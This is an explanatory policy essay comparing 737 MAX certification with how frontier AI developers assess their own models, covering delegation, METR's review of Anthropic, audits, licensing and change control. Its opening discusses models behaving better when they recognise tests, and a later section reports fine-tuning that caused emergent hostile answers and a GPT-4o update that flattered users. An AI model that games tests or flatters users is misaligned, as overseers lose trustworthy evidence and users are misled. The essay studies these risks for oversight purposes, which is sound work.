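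A model can behave better in tests than in use without intending to deceive anyone, because training can reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests and fail to teach it elsewhere. The behaviour comes from the model's weights, so there is no separate switch to find, as there was at Volkswagen. Pedestrian detectors have a simpler version of the problem, since a network may detect an inflatable dummy on an empty track more easily than a person in a crowded street, without recognising the test in any meaningful sense.

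### How recognition weakens test evidence

In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the tests that it fails to recognise provide evidence about real use. If it recognises a share q of n failure-free tests, the rule of three becomes:

3 / ((1 − q)n)

For 10,000 tests without a failure, this gives:

| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
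|---|---|
| None | 3 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 3 in 100 |
| All | No bound |

Nobody knows q for a given model. Testers can count how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Adding more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

Clean results lose value when a model may behave better in tests than in use, but a failure is still informative because it shows that the model can fail even under test conditions. For the shop that uses a language model to handle refunds, developers could make tests harder to recognise by replaying real customers' emails with names and account details changed. They could also measure behaviour in service, which is how Volkswagen was exposed, by having staff check a random sample of completed refunds. If staff checked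 3,000 refunds and found no errors, the shop could claim an error rate below one in 1,000 for that version and that mix of customers. This method suits refunds because a wrong payment costs little and the shop can usually recover it. For a failure that kills people or cannot be undone, waiting for evidence from real use means accepting the risk that the tests were supposed to measure.

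## Deciding who certifies: delegation after the 737 MAX and AI developers' self-assessment

Someone has to decide whether a developer's test evidence is enough, and the people best able to judge a new product usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Aviation handles this through delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's staff determine on the regulator's behalf whether a product meets the rules. Under the old rule, a manufacturer may check its own work if somebody else wrote the standard and can overrule the result. Most developers of advanced AI rely on self-assessment, judging the safety of their products without acting for a regulator.

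### How delegated certification works

For more than 70 years, American aviation regulators have let people in industry carry out some of their checks. At first they appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers but answered to the regulator for this part of the job. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company select and manage the employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

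Members of Boeing's unit could approve test plans, witness tests and find that a design complied with particular regulations. They could also issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA chose which findings to delegate, and only the FAA could issue the type certificate, which approves the design.

Regulators delegate certification work because they lack the staff to review everything and aircraft have become more complex. European authorities do much the same. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress repeatedly told the FAA to streamline certification, mainly to get new safety technology into aircraft sooner. The latest such law dates from 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

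Until then, delegation seemed to work. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, US airlines went more than nine years without a passenger death. This is only weak evidence for the ODA, because many aircraft in service had designs approved before 2009, and passengers' safety also depends on crews, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

### How MCAS got past the FAA

MCAS's problems began with its hazard rating. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) describes how Boeing first limited the software to moving the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. That movement caused no serious difficulty in a simulator, so Boeing rated an MCAS failure as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The rating allowed one failure in 100,000 flight hours, a target that a single sensor can usually meet, and put the software at assurance level C. Level C did not require a detailed analysis of individual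 component failures, so Boeing did not test what would happen if a vane failed and MCAS activated repeatedly.

Later tests showed that MCAS was too weak at low speeds, so Boeing raised its limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Boeing considered failures at low speed less dangerous and did not test the hazard in a simulator again.

The low rating also reduced outside scrutiny. According to Hampton and Daniels, the FAA would not have joined audits of level C software from an established supplier even before Boeing had an ODA, so delegation was not the only cause. The FAA decided how closely to look based on an incorrect rating that the manufacturer had supplied.

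The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the stronger MCAS. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities led by former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart, published its report in October 2019. The panel found that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS across several documents and never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

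The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA. The House committee published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents had perceived such pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, and only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Part of the failure was concealment. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed a prompt response, and the House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the test. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

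### Boeing's authority since the crashes

In November 2019, the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. The failure had been in approving the design, which this change did not address. An aircraft could match its approved design and still have a dangerous MCAS.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each member of a company's certification unit individually. It may not delegate findings about a critical new design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Supervisors who interfere with unit members face civil penalties, and FAA employees can no longer earn bonuses for meeting manufacturer-driven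 certification schedules.

The Act made it punishable to interfere with company employees who make findings for the FAA. It also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit of these employees, which left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate against unit members, particularly when setting salaries or ranking staff for furlough.

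Boeing never lost its entire ODA. The FAA renewed it for three years in 2022 and for another three in 2025. On 29 September 2025, the agency also began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

### How developers judge frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers publish safety frameworks in which they list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. Some also publish risk reports in which they apply their framework to their current models.

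Laws now require parts of this. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission reports on their riskiest models and, with some exceptions, use outside evaluators. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

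For most of the high-risk uses the AI Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and then declares that the system complies. No outside body has to agree before the system goes on sale.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who judges the product | Main official sanction |
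|---|---|---|---|
| FAA delegation | The regulator | The manufacturer's staff, for the regulator | Refusing the certificate or withdrawing the authority |
| EU internal control | The law and technical standards | The provider | Fines or withdrawal from the market |
| EU code of practice | The developer, within the code's criteria | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Fines or restrictions on the model |
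| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Fines |

Governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute does so with developers' cooperation but cannot forbid a release. The US government has no formal approval system, but it has had developers limit access to their models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities.

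### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators have had unusually close access to the AI developer Anthropic. One threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. Under the July 2026 wording, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

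In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from automated research as low. In it, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. The central estimate in that version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

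METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

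The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's private central estimate, so the case is nothing like Boeing's deception of the FAA. But the sentence left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A reader who saw only "not yet" could not know that the company thought the threshold might already have been reached.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. The outside review improved the document, although it came after Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

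### Evidence that readers cannot see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

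Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

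The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The benchmark results alone therefore cannot establish whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two. METR's case for its estimate depends heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

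Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, according to Brinsa. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Outsiders can learn little from that agreement, because both judgements rest on the same evidence, which they cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version and supports a subpoena.

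Boeing's technical data are also confidential, but FAA engineers are entitled to see them and can refuse a certificate if they are not satisfied. Although METR saw the evidence, it has no such power.

### A threshold with several possible answers

The threshold of two is also hard to apply because "twice as fast" can refer to different things. The policy's threshold is about how fast models' capabilities improve, while Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

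These figures may be compatible. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments:

research speed = √(labour × computing)

If computing stays the same, doubling research speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost needed grows over time. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by ten. The formula is an assumption and the polls were emoji votes, so the match with the staff's figure is suggestive at best.

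A developer could choose whichever measure gives the more convenient answer, which is a problem for anyone judging compliance. Aviation standards have ambiguities too, but the manufacturer can't resolve them alone. A developer that writes its own threshold should also state in advance which data and calculation it will use to determine whether a model has crossed it.

### What carries over from Boeing

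The incentive problem is almost the same for AI developers. Their staff judge models that their employers want to release, just as Boeing's staff judged a product that their employer wanted to deliver. In both industries, the company's own rating also determines how much scrutiny follows. Boeing's rating of "major" kept MCAS out of closer review, and an AI developer's finding of "threshold not reached" can postpone the safeguards it promised in its framework.

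Self-assessment can also go wrong without any pressure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for that risk. Publishing the mistake counts in the company's favour, but its own checks had missed it for eleven months.

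The expertise gap between a company and its outside reviewers also exists in AI, where it is probably wider. A few dozen FAA employees could not follow the work of 1,500 Boeing staff. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about half a year's work for one person, and its team needed the company's researchers to explain the numbers.

The analogy does not extend to who sets the standard. Boeing's employees applied regulations that Boeing had not written, for an agency that could withdraw their authority. Because those regulations are public, outsiders could later argue in detail that MCAS had violated them. AI developers mostly apply thresholds that they wrote and can rewrite. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes to two of its thresholds, the scope of redactions and the rules for reviewing such reports, all made since the previous report. There may be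 good reasons for every change, since tests that once separated safe from dangerous models soon become too easy, but Boeing could not have changed the rule on single failures between one aircraft and the next.

Self-certification is less of a problem when someone else sets the standard. American carmakers have long certified their own cars, without government approval before sale. In 2024 the US road safety regulator issued a standard for automatic emergency braking that includes tests with pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Carmakers will judge their own pedestrian detectors against it, but any laboratory with a test dummy and a track can repeat the tests, and the regulator can order a recall. No equivalent test exists for whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon or is dangerously speeding up AI research.

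Changes to a learned component are also harder to review. MCAS became dangerous when a single number was raised from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and an FAA engineer who saw that change would have had an obvious reason to reopen the rating. Retraining a model leaves no such number for a reviewer to notice, so a written description of the change is not enough. An outside assessor needs to measure the new model's behaviour or see the developer's measurements, which makes access more important than it is for conventional software.

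### The developers' case

Developers have three main arguments for judging their own models: speed, expertise and confidentiality.

Certification of the 737 MAX took about five years, from Boeing's application in 2012 to the FAA's approval in 2017, while AI developers release new models every few months. A review that took as long as aviation's would end after the model had been replaced. But a narrow outside check can be quick. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government on the model's hacking risks. Two weeks is enough to test some capabilities but not to examine how a company trains, monitors and protects its models.

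Expertise is a stronger argument for delegation. Developers know how they trained a model, which tests have become too easy and where earlier versions went wrong. Regulators would struggle to hire enough people with that knowledge. This is a reason to involve developers' staff in the assessment, as the FAA involves Boeing's, but it does not justify letting the developer also set the standard and make the final decision.

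Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for confidentiality. Some safety information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. This seems right for information such as how to get round a safeguard, but it is less convincing for evidence about whether the company has crossed its own threshold, because the public needs that evidence most when the company has a commercial reason to withhold it.

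Anthropic has accepted more outside scrutiny than American law requires. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's earlier reviewers worked under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not veto publication and made no redactions. It gave up the veto under new terms announced in October 2026. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified.

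Anthropic compares having METR's researchers inside the company to banking, where regulators place resident inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank inspectors work for a government that can penalise the bank, while METR's researchers are there at the company's invitation.

### Protecting the assessors

The cheapest remedy is to protect the people who make the judgement. Penalties for interference are one protection, and a company can also give its assessors a separate reporting line and have someone outside the product team set their pay. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities. These protections help only when an employee notices a problem and is willing to risk a career over it. Boeing's experience suggests that pressure on assessors can continue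 after a reorganisation. AI company staff also often own shares in their employer, which gives them a personal stake in a release even if nobody pressures them.

Outside assessors also need independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because the rules for financial auditors would force it to withdraw over conflicts of interest, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them.

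In its November findings, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company, which is some evidence against the first charge but does not address the charge about authority. Stricter independence rules would also shrink the pool of qualified assessors, because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people have worked for a developer or have friends at one.

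### Disclosing design changes

MCAS might have received closer review if Boeing had been required to tell the engineers who accepted its rating that the software had become four times as strong. A similar rule for AI would require developers to report changes that could undermine an earlier assessment, such as a jump in a dangerous capability, access to new tools or the removal of a safeguard. Developers should report these changes to whoever made that assessment, because some people at the FAA knew about MCAS's new strength but the information didn't reach those who needed it.

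Disclosure takes fairly little work and leaves the developer free to act quickly, but somebody has to decide which changes must be reported. Assessors will get more notices than they can review if developers report every retraining, but developers who choose what to report may leave out an important change. A rule that covers only released models would also miss those that a company uses internally, sometimes for months. And disclosure gives assessors no power to stop a developer from going ahead.

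### Third-party audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and its decision-making. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves and are separate from aviation's assurance levels.

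Level 1 matches best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

In the 737 MAX case, Boeing misled a regulator with legal powers and decades of experience, so an audit at either of the levels available now could miss similar conduct by an AI developer. Such audits should still catch overconfident claims and honest mistakes, such as an unnoticed gap in a safeguard. Both are probably more common than fraud.

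Auditors also have an incentive to be lenient if the company they assess selects and pays them. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in the outcome. This does not make the proposal wrong, but someone without that interest should estimate what it would cost.

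Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as a model or its surrounding software changes. The proposal therefore sets conditions under which each finding expires and calls for continuous automated monitoring between full audits. This would be expensive, and there are not yet enough qualified auditors.

According to Anthropic, leading AI companies have pledged at the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, each company still chooses the evaluator, the scope and the date. Governments could make audits harder to avoid by requiring them for public contracts, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

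### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission before training or releasing certain models. Licensing is the only one of these remedies that lets somebody outside the company block a dangerous model before its release. It is also the most burdensome. Delays would postpone the benefits of safe models, small companies would find the paperwork hardest to afford, and a cautious official may refuse a useful product because officials are blamed more for an accident than they are credited for a benefit.

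The US government's restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models worked somewhat like temporary licences, but without a public standard like aviation's. Developers cannot prepare to meet a standard they do not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the same one to everyone. Licensing would therefore need written criteria first, and nobody has yet written criteria for general-purpose models as definite as those for an aircraft's controls.

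A licensing agency would also face the shortage of specialists that led the FAA to delegate. It could not hire enough of them to examine every model, so it would probably ask developers' staff or private auditors to do much of the work. It would then need to protect those assessors, learn about design changes in time and check the risk ratings itself, as the FAA failed to do with MCAS.

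## Deciding when a change needs new approval or new training

Assessors rarely look closely at a change that somebody has described as minor. In aviation, the more a change affects an aircraft, the more new evidence the manufacturer must produce and the more training pilots must complete. This rule works if engineers can tell which functions a change affects, and if the people who describe the change gain nothing by making it look small. Boeing had a great deal to gain by making the changes on the 737 MAX look small. With a learned component, engineers also cannot tell from the change itself which functions it will affect.

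### How the 737 MAX stayed a 737

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967. It approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative, through an amended type certificate, which extends the approval of an older design to a changed version. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft until 2011, when American Airlines was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus after buying only from Boeing for more than a decade. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites an analyst's estimate that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

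In June 2012, Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 significant changes from the previous 737, of which 94 were to the aircraft's systems. Boeing mentioned MCAS only briefly in the list, as one of the software changes. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved design must generally bring the affected areas up to current regulations, with exceptions such as when compliance would be impractical. How an applicant describes a change can therefore determine which regulations apply to it.

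Certifying an aircraft as a derivative of an older design is sensible in itself, because pilots and mechanics already know the older design and its service record is evidence about every part that stays the same.

### The promise of no simulator training

The FAA sorts crew training for a new version of an aircraft into five levels, A to E. At level A, pilots may only have to read a bulletin. Level B can be a computer course with a test at the end, and level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing made level B a design objective for the MAX because simulator time is expensive for airlines and few MAX simulators existed.

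In December 2011, almost five years before the FAA ruled on crew training for the 737 MAX, Boeing signed a contract agreeing to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the MAX and the older 737 interchangeably. Boeing would also cover the extra training expenses if the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of crew training. The House committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, but this includes 115 aircraft that Southwest only had an option to buy. The exposure would be $280 million for the 280 aircraft Southwest had received or firmly ordered. The committee also assumed that a simulator requirement would trigger the $1 million payments, although Southwest described the condition as whether its pilots could fly the two aircraft interchangeably.

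The target shaped how Boeing's staff described MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. An employee who made findings on the FAA's behalf approved the plan. The description was technically accurate, but MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than Speed Trim did.

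In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots of the older 737 would not need a simulator course to fly the 737 MAX, two years before the FAA decided. In March 2016, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA agreed. Boeing redesigned MCAS the same month to give it more control over the aircraft, and the FAA officials responsible for crew training did not learn of this until after the Lion Air crash.

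A commercial target set in advance can lead a company's staff to describe each change in whatever way keeps the target within reach. The target can also affect the design. According to the House committee, Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed system, which could have helped pilots when speed sensors failed, partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement. An FAA memo of May 2015 records that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training.

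### What the Boeing documents establish

Boeing maintains that it did not hide MCAS, and that its employees repeatedly identified it to the FAA by name and as new. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that the programme aimed to avoid simulator training for safety reasons, because a pilot may fly an older 737 in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon, and should not have to remember which one it is. That is a good reason to make the two aircraft handle alike, but not a good reason to leave a function that only one of them has out of the manual.

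The contract, the target and the plan for naming MCAS are documented, but Boeing's intent is harder to establish. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, concluded that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had deceived people deliberately or shown poor judgement. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

The claim that simulator training would have prevented the crashes is also an inference. In 2015, FAA officials listed six systems on the MAX that might need more than level B training, and MCAS was not among them. A simulator course based on that list might have taught pilots nothing about an MCAS failure. Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots in January 2020, when it was clear what the training had to cover.

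### Why a small model retraining can have large effects

A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so adding night images to a pedestrian detector's training data may also change what it detects in daylight.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The researchers chose both the training data and the questions to study harmful behaviour, so the 20 percent figure does not show how often ordinary updates would cause such answers. But a reviewer who knew only that the developer had added 6,000 coding examples would not have thought to test the model's views on people.

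An ordinary update to GPT-4o similarly surprised OpenAI in April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. The company later said that its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

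Developers also update learned components far more often than manufacturers release new versions of an airliner. A developer that retrains a model every month has to judge the size of a change 60 times in the five years that Boeing took to certify the MAX.

### A better model with 700 new errors

Developers usually justify an update by its average performance. Suppose a component that screens medical scans makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases. After retraining it makes 1,500, but 700 of them are in cases that the old version got right:

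| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 97,300 | 700 | 98,000 |
| Old version wrong | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Total | 98,500 | 1,500 | 100,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 98 to 98.5 percent. The retraining corrected 1,200 errors and introduced 700.

If nobody checked the component's answers, and all errors did equal harm, the new version would clearly be better. But radiologists who have used the old version for a year know where it tends to fail. Suppose it struggles with patients who have metal implants, so they study those scans closely and trust it elsewhere. They catch 80 percent of errors where they expect them and 10 percent where they don't. For simplicity, suppose they expected all of the old version's errors and none of the new ones:

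| | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| New version, old errors | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| New version, new errors | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| New version, total | 1,500 | 710 | 790 |

The component makes a quarter fewer errors, yet almost twice as many get past the radiologists. They would have to catch about 66 percent of the new errors to do as well as before. The catch rates are invented, but *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports the same effect in experiments. An update that made the AI more accurate could make people and the AI perform worse together if it conflicted with what users had learned about the old version.

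Training the users can solve this if the new errors have a pattern. If most of the 700 come from one type of scanner, the developer can tell the radiologists, who will check those scans more closely. If they then catch 80 percent of all errors, they miss only 300. Pilots receive similar training for a new version of an aircraft. The amount of training users need depends on the new errors, not on how much work the developer did. Training helps little if the new errors are random.

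Developers can also discourage new errors during retraining. Bansal and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for errors in cases that the old version got right. In a simple form, the loss on example i becomes:

(1 + λcᵢ) × L(h(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the old version was right on that example and 0 if it was wrong, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 4, a new error counts five times as much as an old one that remains. A large λ keeps the new version close to the old one, so the new version may correct fewer old errors.

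### Full reapproval and impact analysis

The simplest rule is to treat every retrained component as a new product. Developers would then gain nothing by understating a change. But the old version, with its known faults, would stay in service until the new one was approved. Developers would also submit changes in batches, making it harder to work out which change caused a problem.

European aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that matters to airworthiness, and every other change is major. An approved design organisation can approve its own minor changes, but EASA approves most major ones.

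Engineers classify a software change by doing an impact analysis. They list the requirements that changed and trace them to the code. They then find everything else that depends on that code's results, timing or memory, and retest those parts. They don't need to retest the rest because it is identical to the version they already tested.

For a retrained network, this analysis cannot go further than the weights, since any of them may have changed. The cautious conclusion is that retraining may have affected every output, so developers have to rerun all of the component's tests. This is easier than retesting an aircraft, because a computer can run the old and new versions on 100,000 stored images overnight. Developers can then use the results to classify the change by how many errors are new, which scenarios they fall in and how much harm they could do.

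Impact analysis still works for the parts around the network. For example, a rule that sends a scan to a doctor when confidence is below 90 percent depends on the old network's calibration, and the new network may report higher confidence when it is wrong. Engineers can trace each of these dependencies and recheck every threshold and run-time monitor.

AI developers have classified changes by the resources that go into a model. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Such triggers are easy to check and hard to dispute, but the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users would have fallen well below them.

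### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers manufacturers a third option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

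An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with such a plan. The software tells a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it on 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle in 237 patients and of the right ventricle in 222. Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain the software on images from more patients, to improve the views of the right ventricle. Under the FDA's guidance, it would go through these steps (the retraining and its criteria are invented):

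1. It describes the change precisely. "Retraining on more images to improve right-ventricle views" could qualify, but "improving performance" would be too vague. The change must also keep the device within its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol stating where the new data will come from, how it will retrain and test the model, and which results the new version must achieve. For example, right-ventricle views must improve and left-ventricle views must not get worse. The protocol also covers how it will install the update and inform users.
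3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change, alone and in combination with any others in the plan.
4. The FDA reviews the plan and authorises it as part of the device.
5. The manufacturer retrains the model and follows the protocol. If the new version meets every criterion, the manufacturer can release it without another application and keeps a record of the results. If it fails one, the plan does not permit its release.

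A change outside the plan, such as diagnosing heart disease from the images, would need a new application.

This arrangement makes the manufacturer commit to a test before it has a finished update it wants to sell. That counters what Boeing did, which was to commit to a result, level B, and work backwards. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment.

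If the scan-screening component had a plan that required only "no more errors than before", the version with 700 new errors would pass. A better plan would also limit new errors, perhaps to 100 in 100,000 cases, and set a separate limit for each type of patient. The manufacturer should also add fresh test cases regularly, because if it tries 20 retrained versions on the same 240 patients and keeps the best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck.

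### Over-the-air updates and Waymo's recalls

Carmakers can now change a car's behaviour by sending it new software over a mobile network. In the United States they do not need approval first, and the cars often already have the update when the carmaker reports a software recall to the regulator. Under a United Nations regulation that the EU, Japan and other countries apply, a carmaker must assess whether an update affects an approved system and go back to the approval authority if it does.

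Fixing problems quickly is a safety advantage. Waymo changed its operations on 20 April 2026, the same day that one of its empty cars encountered a flooded road, according to NHTSA's record of the flooded-road recall. But a quick fix may not work, and Waymo's recalls show how hard it is to tell whether a fix has worked.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November 2026. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed the police-signal problem with new software before it filed the recall, while the closed-lane problem still had no final remedy.

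According to NHTSA, Waymo's June update for its earlier recall over construction zones was meant to recognize the zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Its filing described these changes but gave no figures for how well the new software performed.

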